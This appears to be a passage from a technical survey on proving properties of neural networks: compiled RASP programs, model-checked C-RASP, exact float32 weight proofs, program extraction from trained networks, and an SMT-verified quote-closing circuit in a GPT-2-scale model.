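In newer work on an extended version of the benchmark, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*) trained a separate neural network to recognise circuits in models it had not seen. It reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 held-out cases, while another method, fitted to each model separately, reached 0.950. A module boundary needs a complete list of connections, and these scores don't guarantee one. If a model has 400 connections outside the circuit, an AUROC of 0.95 means that the average circuit connection ranks below 20 of them. An engineer who keeps only the top-ranked connections will either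 miss real influences or include many false ones.

Installing a known program in natural-looking weights is unreliable. Tan and colleagues tried it with 30 more compiled programs and kept only the 8 that passed their check. They also say they know of no established way to get a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, which limits tests of this kind to artificial models like these.

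### Proofs about the program

If a network is compiled from a program, we can prove things about the program instead of the weights. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) do this in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* for C-RASP, a version of RASP whose main operation counts how many positions so far satisfy a condition. Their programs decide whether a string belongs to a language (a set of strings). For example, a program that recognises balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets so far at every position. It accepts the string if the closing count never exceeds the opening count and the two are equal at the end.

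The researchers translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, and pass them to a model checker called Kind2. Each rule of the program becomes a named variable, and each count becomes a running total that increases by 0 or 1 at each position. The proof therefore follows the program's structure, and the checker can cover strings of every length by analyzing how the variables change from one position to the next. It can prove that two programs accept exactly the same strings, or that one accepts only strings the other accepts. If the claim is false, the checker returns a string on which the claim fails. The general problem is undecidable, so the checker can't succeed on every program.

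Jiang and colleagues combined the checker with a random search that proposes small programs. Whenever a proof failed, the counterexample went back into the search. Given a reference program, they looked for a simpler one that they could prove equivalent, and succeeded for 15 of 18 languages within 300 seconds each. When they had only labelled examples and a partial specification that the program must provably satisfy, they succeeded for 11 of 18. The programs have about 3 to 20 short rules. The search found no accurate program for four other languages that C-RASP cannot express, such as strings with an even number of a's.

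An equivalence proof can't detect errors in its reference program. One of the benchmark languages contains the strings with at least one "a", but the appendix's program for it counts b's. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the checker would certify another program that makes the same mistake.

No network weights appear in these proofs. To apply one to a transformer, an engineer would also have to prove that the transformer carries out the program, including its exact counting, in the computer's actual arithmetic.

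### Spec2Weights: proofs about the numbers the computer runs

In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove claims about the weights themselves. They gave a language model a plain-language specification, such as the checksum rule for card numbers, and had it write a short Python program that sets every weight of a small network without using training data. They then tried to prove that the network, running in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic (float32), gives the right answer on every input in a stated set.

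Rounding is the obstacle to a proof of this kind. Float32 represents every whole number up to $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) exactly, but not $2^{24} + 1$. If the weights are whole numbers or short binary fractions, every value in a layer is a multiple of a fixed small unit. If the absolute values of the terms that feed a neuron, measured in that unit, never add up to more than $2^{24}$, no partial sum needs rounding, whatever the order of addition. The real network then computes exactly what the mathematical one does, so a proof about the mathematical network also holds for the real one.

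Twelve of the 15 networks in the main set passed, one of them after a correction. These examples show how the proofs differ:

| Network | Weights (nonzero) | Inputs covered | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 8,840 (626) | 327,680 | Try every input | 4.5 s |
| Card checksum | 31,298 (21,360) | $10^{16}$ digit strings | Track reachable states | 0.1 s |
| Sudoku checker | 177,878 (2,674) | All $9^{81}$ filled grids | Match weights to a template | under 1 s |
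| Chess check detector | 194,618 (2,337) | Boards of legal type | Solver, one king square at a time | 63 s |
| Shortest paths | 177 (11) | Graphs of any size | Check one update, then induction | 2 s |

Of the other three networks, one is a tax calculator whose output is provably within \$1.90 of the correct amount, and two do statistical tasks that have no exact answer.

The checksum proof is fast because the network has a boundary with one variable. The rule turns each of 16 digits into a number from 0 to 9 and checks whether the total is divisible by 10. The language model wrote weights that make every hidden neuron depend on the input only through that total, which has 145 possible values, from 0 to 144. In a trained network, each hidden neuron would normally have its own weighted sum, and the number of combinations to track could be enormous.

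The shortest-path network is the best example in this literature of contracts that chain. Each point in a graph stores a closeness $c$, which is 4,096 minus its distance from the start, or 0 if the distance is larger. In every round, the point receives the best value $m$ that its neighbours offer, which is a neighbour's closeness minus the length of the connecting edge. The network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(m - c) = \max(c, m) \quad \text{for } c \ge 0$$

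Edge lengths are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so $c$ lies between 0 and 4,096 and $m$ between −5 and 4,096. The program checks all 17 million pairs. The result is always a whole number between 0 and 4,096, so each round's output satisfies the next round's assumption exactly, leaving no error to amplify. By induction, the proof covers graphs of every size, provided the network runs for enough rounds. The proof also implies that, with edges of length 5, the network should first be wrong 820 steps from the start, and it was.

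The researchers tested the method on new problems by having fresh sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 write networks for 30 randomly generated specifications. Twenty-five first attempts were provably exact. The other five, all for tax schedules, were not exact but were within \$0.11 at every whole dollar in tests. An open model with 27 billion parameters passed 23 of the 30 under the looser test-based rule, and 25 when it had more time to reason and could run its code.

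The proofs caught errors that tests would miss. The researchers broke the networks by changing single weights, and in 42 of 567 cases 20,000 random inputs did not reveal the damage. But the proofs would not catch a wrong specification, and most of the networks give wrong answers without warning on inputs outside the stated set. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not certify any transformers. Softmax attention produces values that aren't short binary fractions, so the exactness argument would not apply directly to transformers, and a proof would need error bounds instead.

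### The theorem and the running network

The shortest-path network fails at the first step in 16-bit arithmetic. That format can't represent every whole number above 2,048, so it rounds 4,091, the closeness of a point at distance 5. The theorem remains true, but it describes a different network from the one that runs. Similar mismatches arise when software exports a model to another format, changes the padding of an input or reorders operations.

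*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to close these gaps in Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker. An engineer defines a network once, as a graph of basic operations with a precise mathematical meaning, and uses the same graph to run the network, compute bounds and prove theorems. The graph's numbers can be exact reals, float32 values or intervals. An outside verifier may supply a certificate, but Lean checks it against the graph before accepting it.

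This reduces how much software an engineer has to trust, but the fast GPU routines are outside the proofs and still have to be trusted. George and colleagues mark them as explicit boundaries. The framework also doesn't find modules. Layers fit together only if the shapes of their inputs and outputs match, which is a very weak contract, and the engineer still has to state and prove anything about their ranges or meanings.

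### From compiled to trained networks

A RASP program shows one way a transformer could compute a function, but not that training finds it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav trained transformers on several of their tasks and found that the programs helped predict how many layers and heads were needed. The attention patterns matched the programs less reliably. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the match varied between tasks and was only partial for reversing a string.

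Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that short RASP programs describe functions that are easy for transformers to represent. Experiments by Jiang and colleagues show that transformers can still fall far short of learning such functions. For each language in the table, they used a search to find a program and proved it equivalent to the reference on strings of every length. They also trained transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens. The table gives the transformers' accuracy in per cent.

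| Language | Up to 50 tokens | 51 to 100 | 101 to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of one letter than the other | 100 | 99.6 | 97.7 |
| Only a's | 97.9 | 86.8 | 84.7 |
| "ab" repeated | 98.1 | 91.6 | 90.9 |
| Up to four alternating blocks of a's and b's | 66.4 | 49.8 | 49.9 |

Better training might improve these figures, and on a sorting task the transformers stayed at 100 per cent for all lengths. But a transformer that scores 85 per cent on "only a's" isn't running the program that solves the task, so proofs about that program don't apply to the transformer.

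Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar gap with identical architectures. After more than 10 million examples, networks trained on the card checksum were still no better than chance, with 49 to 51 per cent accuracy. Training did reach 100 per cent on every kind of Sudoku grid they tested. But the template proof relies on the pattern that the language model wrote into the weights, so it would apply to a trained network only if that network contained the same pattern.

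Tools validated on compiled models can also be less reliable on trained ones. Mondorf and colleagues' search method passed its test on compiled transformers, but the circuits it found in a trained string editor didn't combine reliably. A verified program could still help if someone could extract it from a trained model, or substitute it for a learned part and bound the difference between the two. Jiang and colleagues know of no usable way to translate a trained model into a program, because existing translations start from a class of idealised transformers.

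## Replacing learned parts with programs

If a verified program can do a network's job, an engineer can run the program and discard the network. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose this for powerful AI in *Provably safe systems*. In their plan, a neural network learns a task, an interpretability tool turns what it has learned into ordinary code, and a theorem prover shows that the code meets a specification that people have approved. They expect powerful deployed systems "will generally not be neural networks", because language models look too messy to verify directly.

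Tegmark and Omohundro argue that replacing learned parts with programs loses nothing. In their view, networks learn better than other software because training can follow gradients, which a search through all possible programs cannot do. Once trained, a network is only one way of organising a parallel computation, and they see no reason why conventional code should be slower. Their evidence for this is thin because it comes from basic tasks, such as interpolating between points in a few dimensions.

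The code would come with a proof, and secure hardware would not run code without one. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One checker for the proof language Metamath is 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both the code and the proof, as long as they trust the checker, the hardware and the specification.

This plan puts the module boundary in the program instead of the network. A function in a program takes named arguments and returns a value, and a programmer who avoids shared variables can ensure that nothing else influences it. If the values are whole numbers or symbols, there are no small errors to amplify. The proof can be divided the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro note that finding two proofs of length $n$ separately requires searching about $2^n + 2^n$ candidates, compared with $2^{2n}$ for one proof of twice the length.

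Interpretability then only has to supply candidate code. As with compact proofs, a wrong interpretation can't make a proved statement false, but it can produce a program that does the task badly or has no proof.

### Three claims about a program and a network

Papers on program extraction make three kinds of claim that are easy to confuse:

- **Sample match:** the program and the network agree on inputs drawn at random.
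- **Full match:** they agree, within a stated tolerance, on every input in a stated set.
- **Specification proof:** the program has a stated property on every input in the set.

If the program runs in the network's place, the specification proof is the whole guarantee, and the sample match only shows that the program is still useful. If the network keeps running, the engineer needs a full match as well. For a network $N$, a program $P$ and an input set $X$,

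$$|N(x) - P(x)| \le \delta \ \text{ and } \ P(x) \le c - \delta \ \text{ for all } x \in X \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N(x) \le c$$

Allowing the program to differ from the learned part by some tolerance loosens the bound on the network, as it did for the certified image circuits. The two must match within that tolerance on every input the proof covers, so testing them on a sample of inputs is not enough.

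A program can also replace a single part of a network while the rest keeps running. An engineer can then prove a contract for the program, but still needs contracts for the learned parts around it, and all these contracts must be compatible at a boundary inside the network.

### Programs from small recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction step for small recurrent networks. (Tegmark is a co-author.) A recurrent network reads a list one element at a time and keeps a vector $h$, the hidden state, as its memory:

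$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the current element, $y_i$ is the output, and $f$ and $g$ are small feed-forward networks. The method, called MIPS, has four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes to find a very small one that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify its weights by changing the coordinates of the hidden state, then round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
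3. Collect the hidden states that occur on the training data, group them into clusters, and label every cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for simple formulas that reproduce the resulting tables for $f$ and $g$, and put them into a Python loop.

For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are $0.2 + 1.5k$ for $k = 1, 2, 4, 5$, and the program can work with the label $k$.

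In the network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, which MIPS labels with two bits. With $c$ and $d$ as the next digits of the two numbers, the extracted program updates the bits $a$ and $b$ like this:

$$a \leftarrow b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad b \leftarrow 1 \text{ if } b + c + d > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The bit $a$ is the output digit and $b$ is the carry, as in the addition children learn to do on paper. The program found this method without human-written code to copy.

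MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The benchmark includes only tasks that the recurrent networks learned perfectly, so this result measures how often extraction works after perfect training. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 of the tasks when given examples and three attempts at each. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Newer language models would probably do better. Tegmark and Omohundro list having a language model write the code directly as the other way to obtain the program.

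Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. Sometimes noise puts a few wrong entries into the table, so no simple formula fits it. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network stores information in a continuous quantity that does not split into clusters.

Even the successful programs can have awkward variables. The program for a running total starts a variable at 884, subtracts each number it reads, and outputs 884 minus the result. A contract can handle such a variable, but someone has to work out that it equals 884 minus the total.

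For the adder, they also gave a specification proof. They translated the Python program into Dafny, a language with a built-in theorem prover, added the necessary annotations by hand, and proved that the program adds ten-bit numbers correctly. Testing all of the roughly one million pairs of ten-bit numbers would also have worked. The proof covers only the program. For the recurrent network, the evidence is a sample match, a perfect score on 65,536 test examples.

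A full match looks within reach for such a network. Let $c_s$ be the centre of the cluster for state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state the program moves to from $s$ on input $x$. A verifier would have to show, for some radius $r$, that

$$\lVert h - c_s \rVert \le r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lVert f(h, x) - c_{s'} \rVert \le r$$

for every state and every input. If the starting state also lies close enough to its centre, and $g$ gives the right digit throughout each cluster, the network follows the program on numbers of any length. The adder has four states and four possible pairs of digits, which makes sixteen checks on a small network. Each step's guarantee is the next step's assumption, as in the shortest-path network, and errors never exceed $r$. The argument fails if no radius satisfies all sixteen checks.

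### RASP programs from trained transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from transformers they trained in the ordinary way, the reverse of what Tracr does. They start with an exact translation. Every path through the transformer becomes its own variable, and they multiply the matrices along the path into a table indexed by tokens or positions. The hidden dimensions disappear, and every table entry refers to something readable, such as "the token b at position 4".

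Huang and colleagues prove that the program gives the same output as the transformer on every input ($\delta = 0$), assuming layer normalisation always divides by the same constant. In real layer normalisation the divisor varies, so they replace it with a trained constant. This worked for most of the models they could decompile but failed on others, including one that recognises brackets nested up to three deep.

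The exact program can be far too long to read, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines for a one-layer transformer and 16,201,616 for a four-layer one. The method therefore prunes the program by causal intervention, using trainable gates to replace inputs with constants wherever this barely changes the predictions. It also replaces learned tables and MLP functions with simple operations from a library where these work equally well. Both programs shrank to three lines, which compute each character's frequency and use it as that character's score.

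Another extracted program copies a string in which no token repeats. It has two attention steps:

1. Each position records the token just before it.
2. The current position finds the place whose recorded token equals the current token, and outputs the token there.

When the model has seen "k m p" and a separator and has just repeated "k", the program outputs "m", because the token recorded at "m" is "k". Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models, and the pipeline recovers it automatically.

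Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program gives the same answer as the transformer on at least 90 per cent of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. They trained the transformers only on strings shorter than 50 tokens. For eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, the transformers also worked on longer strings, and all eight were successfully decompiled. For the formal languages, 14 of 17 transformers worked on longer strings, and nine of those were successfully decompiled. No transformer that failed on longer strings could be decompiled.

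Pruning thus replaces an exact but unreadable program with a short one that may disagree with the transformer on one input in ten. To extend the match from sampled inputs to all inputs, an engineer would have to bound the effect of the deleted lines. This is easy for some lines. A variable that averages over tokens has non-negative entries that sum to 1, so a deleted line that multiplies it by a table can only change a logit by an amount between the smallest and largest entries in one row of the table. But pruning deleted millions of lines from the four-layer program, and adding up a separate worst case for each would give a useless bound, as happened on a smaller scale in the Max-of-4 proofs.

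The short programs could also help prove specifications. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted version of their language, without position variables and with rounded values, expresses exactly the same functions as C-RASP. Jiang and colleagues use a model checker to verify C-RASP programs on strings of every length. An extracted program in this restricted form could go straight to the checker, although rounding may change what the program does and would need its own error bound.

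### Python programs for attention heads

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) replaces part of single attention heads in full language models with programs. In each resulting program head, a program computes the attention pattern in place of the QK circuit, while the learned OV circuit still determines what the head copies.

A language model writes each candidate program from a summary of a head's strongest attention weights on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The program is a Python function meant to predict the head's attention pattern from the text alone. The language model is then given the sentences where its function did best and worst, and can revise it once. For four models with 1,664 heads in total, this produced fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about \$150.

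The score for a program is the overlap between its pattern $\hat{A}$ and the real pattern $A$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

If a token gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two earlier tokens and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is $0.7/1.3$, or 0.54. The weights in each row add up to 1, so a score of 0.79 means the program puts about 12 per cent of the attention in the wrong place. Hayes and colleagues report 0.79 as the average best score for Llama-3B, which has about three billion parameters. For GPT-2 small, they report 0.69 in one place and 0.61 in another.

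Each head gets the best-scoring program from the whole library. For about 96 per cent of GPT-2's heads, that program was one the language model had written for some other head. Many of the programs attend to the first token, with small variations.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in order of score, best first. Replacing 25 per cent of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so this increase adds about 0.15 nats per token to the loss. Wrongly chosen programs raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

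Deleting the same heads is a better baseline for judging the programs. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs did less damage than deleting them at every level tested. In the smaller TinyLlama, the two did not differ until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the easiest heads to imitate are mostly attention sinks, which put their weight on the first token and contribute almost nothing. On six question-answering benchmarks, replacing up to 30 or 40 per cent of heads did little harm, but in GPT-2 deleting heads did about as little harm until half were deleted. Hayes and colleagues' conclusion that programs almost completely capture what these heads do is therefore too strong.

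Program heads help with a proof because their attention patterns depend only on the text, whereas a learned head's pattern depends on everything earlier layers have written to the residual stream. If the program always attends to the previous token, the head's output depends on the vector at one known position. That vector still comes from the residual stream, so the proof must still account for earlier layers, but only for what they write at that position. The next section covers a formally checked circuit for closing quotation marks that uses program heads.

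Some of the programs are less transparent than they look because they may call spaCy, a language-processing library whose grammar parser is itself a trained model. A proof about such a program would also have to cover the parser.

To carry a proof about the modified model over to the original, the engineer has to bound the difference between them. If the program's attention weights are $\hat{a}_j$, the real ones $a_j$, and $v_j$ is the vector the head would copy from token $j$, then

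$$\Big\lVert \sum_j (a_j - \hat{a}_j)\,v_j \Big\rVert \le \max_j \lVert v_j \rVert \sum_j |a_j - \hat{a}_j|$$

On average, the sum on the right is about 0.23 for a score of 0.79. On the worst input it could be as high as 2, its largest possible value, and nobody has proved a smaller upper bound for these heads.

| Program | Sample match | Full match | Specification proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary adder from MIPS | Perfect on test examples | None | Ten-bit addition |
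| Pruned RASP programs | At least 90% of inputs | None after pruning | None |
| Program heads | Partial overlap of attention | None | None |
| C-RASP programs of Jiang and colleagues | No network involved | No network involved | Strings of every length |

None of these programs has both a full match and a specification proof, so none gives a guarantee about a trained network.

### Behaviour that has no short program

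The most serious objection to extracting programs is that most of what large networks learn may have no program worth extracting. Every network is already trivially a program, a short loop of matrix multiplications with the weights as data, so extraction helps only if the new program has parts that a proof can use.

Huang and colleagues think they failed to find short programs for transformers that can't handle longer strings because those models probably learned a mixture of rules of thumb. They also think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied, though it may contain small programs for particular tasks. Similarly, most single weights in sparse transformers had no reliable short rule.

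Tegmark and Omohundro reply that language models do have structure, since researchers keep finding the same kinds of circuits in them and can sometimes split them into modules. They expect powerful AI to speed up this work considerably. They admit that an AI may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can write down its own knowledge as code, in which case that method would become available only after the systems it is meant to make safe. This is one reason they want a separate AI to read the network's weights.

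Length alone shouldn't stop a proof. If a program stores a million facts in a table, a checker can go through them one by one. It is harder to verify graded judgements, such as whether a blurred shape is a pedestrian or how likely a word is in a given sentence. People have tried for decades to write rules for such judgements, but trained networks have done much better. An extracted program would probably add up thousands of weak cues, so it would have the same overlapping influences that made the network hard to verify.

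### Specifications nobody can write

A theorem prover can't verify even a perfect program until someone specifies exactly what the program should do. Such a specification exists for sorting a list, but "harmful" has no exact definition. Tegmark and Omohundro leave writing specifications to people, with AI assistance, and suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

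That is a reasonable reply for computer security, but their plan extends to machines that synthesise DNA only if the design is provably safe for humans. Such a proof would need a formal model of the human body and of everything the molecule might do in it, and no such model exists. A proof based on a simplified model would not cover effects missing from that model. A proof about the shortest-path network has the same limit if its model omits rounding, but an engineer can describe rounding exactly.

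Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist. Computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events violates the property, and a capable adversary may find that sequence. This is correct within the formal model, because checking every case is itself a proof. But that proof can be too long to carry out, as it would be for GPT-2 even on strings of ten tokens. A property can therefore be true but impossible to prove in practice, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence of a flaw.

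### Debugging within a limited scope

A proposal from 2025 gives up on extracting whole networks and on proving that a model never does harm. Interpretability would instead help engineers debug a network on a precisely stated set of inputs. They would work in three stages:

1. Find the mechanism responsible for a failure, then search the set for inputs where the failure happens without the mechanism, or where the mechanism is active and nothing fails.
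2. Change the mechanism so that the failure disappears on the whole set and other behaviour on it stays the same.
3. Prove a limited statement, for example that a certain circuit never activates a forbidden feature on the set.

Software engineers already work like this. They can prove that one routine in a web browser never writes outside its own memory, even though they can't prove that the whole browser will never crash.

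The aim is more modest, but the statements are still universal claims, and the four requirements apply to them on the smaller set. The search in stage 1 is especially hard because it must cover every route through the network, including backups like those in GPT-2 small. To certify the repair, the engineer must also bound all these routes, which takes about as much work as verifying the whole network on that set.

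If the set of inputs is small, as with the indirect-object prompts, running the model on every one is simpler. Circuits help most when the set is too large to enumerate but regular enough to describe in a formula, such as all lists nested to a certain depth within a certain length. The guarantee covers only inputs in that set. An engineer who wants to rely on it in a deployed system also needs a filter that rejects all other inputs, so users lose whatever the model could do with them.

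## A quote-closing circuit proved inside a GPT-2-scale model

Neel Somani, an independent researcher, gives a limited proof of this kind for a language model the size of GPT-2 small in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, a single-author preprint released in May 2026 and revised in July. The task resembles the quote-closing one that Gao and colleagues used for their weight-sparse models. In the May version, Somani proved claims only about a tiny model and called direct proofs at GPT-2's scale intractable. The July version includes such a proof, but he had to alter the model heavily to get it.

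### What the solver checks

The proofs use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula about numbers true. To prove that a circuit has a property, Somani encodes the circuit and the negation of the property as one formula. The property holds if no values satisfy the formula, and any values that do are a counterexample.

Each claim refers to a finite list of prompts $D$, a few candidate tokens (here the single and the double quotation mark) and a reference program $P$ that gives the right answer for each prompt. The circuit $C$ consists of a few edges of the model's computation graph, with the contribution of every other edge set to zero. Its decision $d(C, x)$ on prompt $x$ is the candidate with the higher logit. Somani checks four properties:

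1. Agreement: the circuit makes the same decision as the reference program on every prompt, so $d(C, x) = P(x)$ for all $x$ in $D$.
2. Invariance: prompts that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task, such as the words inside the quotation, get the same decision.
3. Edge necessity: for every edge in the circuit, there is at least one prompt on which deleting that edge changes the decision.
4. Robustness: the decision stays the same when every coordinate of the final residual stream moves by up to $\varepsilon$.

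A circuit that agrees with the reference program is also invariant to irrelevant differences between prompts if the program ignores them, as a program for closing quotes should. Agreement does not guarantee robustness, because the circuit can be right on every prompt by a very small margin.

The margin determines how much disturbance a decision can survive. If the model has no normalisation before its logits, each candidate's logit is a linear function of the final residual stream $r$:

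$$\ell_t(r) = u_t \cdot r + b_t$$

Suppose the circuit chooses $y$ over $t$ with a margin of $m = \ell_y(r) - \ell_t(r)$. Adding a disturbance $\eta$ to the stream changes the margin by $(u_y - u_t) \cdot \eta$. If no coordinate of $\eta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, the most harmful choice sets every coordinate to $\varepsilon$ with the opposite sign to the matching entry of $u_y - u_t$. The margin then falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries, written $\lVert u_y - u_t \rVert_1$. The decision therefore survives every disturbance smaller than the radius

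$$\rho = \frac{m}{\lVert u_y - u_t \rVert_1}$$

For example, let $u_y - u_t = (3, -1)$ and $m = 0.2$. The radius is $0.2/4 = 0.05$, and the disturbance $(-0.05, 0.05)$ lowers the margin by $0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2$. With more than two candidates, the radius is the smallest such ratio over all competitors.

Robustness also has the form of a contract, because it guarantees the decision as long as the disturbance stays within a limit. The other three properties assume that everything outside the circuit contributes zero.

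### The 8,000-parameter model

Somani first trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a 32-token vocabulary to close quotes and to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task has only 128 possible inputs. The solver verified all four properties for a three-edge quote circuit and a six-edge bracket circuit, using $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for robustness.

The model has unusual parts because the solver works best with functions made of straight pieces. GPT-2 uses several functions that are not of this kind, including softmax, the smooth activation function in its MLP layers, and layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation. Somani replaced the activation function with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant and leaves positive ones unchanged. He replaced softmax with sparsemax, which returns the non-negative weights adding up to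 1 that are closest to the scores. For scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0, whereas softmax would give all three positions some weight.

His substitute for layer normalisation, BandNorm, keeps the total of a vector's positive entries and the total of its negative entries within fixed limits. It is also piecewise linear, but the robustness check can handle only one linear piece at a time. When he retrained the model with the same design, the check returned "unknown" for both tasks. For each task, 64 of the 128 inputs lay so close to a boundary between pieces that even a perturbation of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ could cross it. He found no wrong decisions, so the retrained model may have been as robust as the original, but the method could not prove it. A small model trained without normalisation passed at all four radii he tried.

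Somani then replaced the attention heads in the small circuits with program heads like those in the previous section. The programs' language can refer only to token identities and positions, and he accepted a program only if the circuit's decisions stayed correct on every input.

Ordinary retraining after this replacement restored the model's behaviour almost perfectly, but the model learned to do the task without the program heads. A training objective that made each program head important on its own moved the computation into a later head. Somani then applied the objective to the heads jointly as well as individually, and replaced the later head with a program too. The resulting circuits had no learned attention patterns and passed all four checks.

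The changes made the solver's work smaller. The quote circuit with BandNorm needed about 113,000 logical statements per edge, the one without normalisation about 66,000, and the one with program heads about 31,000. (The last circuit has a different set of edges, so only the numbers per edge are comparable.)

### Circuits that missed a few prompts

At GPT-2's scale, Somani first tried to find a circuit in the trained model and then verify it. He set the pass criteria in advance and held out some prompts from the search. He did this for three successive sets of prompts, and each time the sparse circuits were nearly exact but failed on one or a few of the held-out prompts.

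A circuit like this would get an excellent faithfulness score, but a claim that it is right on every prompt would be false. A small test could easily have missed these mistakes, just as it could have missed the rare reading errors in the first section.

For the bracket task, the only exact circuit kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, which makes it useless as a module. Closing a bracket takes the same algorithm as closing a quote, which is to find the opening character and copy its type. A simple algorithm therefore does not guarantee a small circuit.

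The experiment doesn't show why the bracket circuit was so large. The search method may have missed a smaller circuit, or the model may rely on many heads to choose the bracket. Or most heads may contribute very little but still matter on prompts where the two brackets have almost equal logits. Leaving out any one of these heads could then change the choice on some prompt in the list, even if a few heads almost entirely determine it on a typical prompt.

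### Removing layer normalisation

Somani concluded from these failures that "we must build the object we can verify". He trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with sparsemax and LeakyReLU, then removed its layer normalisation in a separate run of 5,000 training steps.

The method comes from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). They replace the divisor in layer normalisation, which varies by token, with its average, a fixed number that they can fold into the neighbouring weights. Replacing every divisor at once ruins the model, so they replace one at a time and let the model recover in between. An extra loss term pushes the stream towards a similar size at every position. They used the method on all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

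The table gives the losses for Somani's models on a collection of web text, in nats per token.

| Model | Loss | Above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, trained by Somani | 3.1340 | |
| With sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 | 0.0629 |
| With sparsemax, LeakyReLU and BandNorm | 3.3300 | 0.1960 |
| With sparsemax and LeakyReLU, normalisation removed | 3.2056 | 0.0716 |

The 0.0087 increase in loss reported in the preprint's abstract for removing normalisation is relative to a model that Somani had already modified. Relative to the ordinary GPT-2 design, the total increase is 0.0716, which raises perplexity by about 7 per cent. Both figures are for the model before he installed any program heads.

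Without layer normalisation, components no longer affect one another's scale, and their direct contributions to a logit can be added together. Baroni and colleagues found that the standard estimate of a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit was off by an average of 49 per cent of the effect's size in the original GPT-2 small, but had zero error in the version without normalisation. Removing normalisation also makes the ratio $S/S'$ in Rushing and Nanda's formula for self-repair exactly 1, so the part of self-repair caused by rescaling disappears.

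Removing normalisation can also cause failures that an average on ordinary text doesn't show. Baroni and colleagues found that their largest model without normalisation performed almost as well as the original on two collections of text. On a third, its average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so very few sequences caused the difference. On those sequences the model was extremely confident in wrong predictions, perhaps because nothing limited the size of its logits any more. Somani's 0.0087 is also an average, so it doesn't rule out such failures in his model.

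### Program heads and frozen parameters

Attention was the other obstacle. A head's score for a token is the dot product of a query and a key, and both depend on the input, so the solver has to reason about products of two unknowns. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) also identify these dot products as a reason transformers are extremely difficult to verify (*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*). A program head has no queries or keys. Its attention weights are constants once the prompt is known, and what it copies is a linear function of the residual stream.

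The learned maps that determine what the head copies still need adjusting, because they were trained with a different attention pattern. In the small model, retraining had let the computation bypass the program heads, so at GPT-2's scale Somani froze every parameter outside those heads and trained only the maps inside them. He also published a hash of the frozen parameters, a short fingerprint that would change if any of them did.

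This restriction makes it impossible for training to create a new bypass. Let $L$ be the operation that sets the output of every program head to zero, and compare the model before and after the adjustment:

$$L(M_{\text{after}})(x) = L(M_{\text{before}})(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

The two models differ only in parameters inside the program heads, which affect the rest of the model only through those heads' output. Once $L$ removes that output, the models compute the same result. The equation holds for any text because it follows from which parameters Somani allowed to change. An engineer who modifies one module of a network could use the same argument to show that every effect of the change passes through that module's output.

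### The verified circuit

The final quote circuit is a chain of three edges that runs from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer (MLP 0), then to the program head, and then to the logits. Somani checked it on 1,280 different prompts, which he fixed in advance and identified by a hash.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference program | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
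| Edge necessity | 640 prompts for each edge |
| Robustness at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | All prompts, with a smallest radius of 0.01515 |

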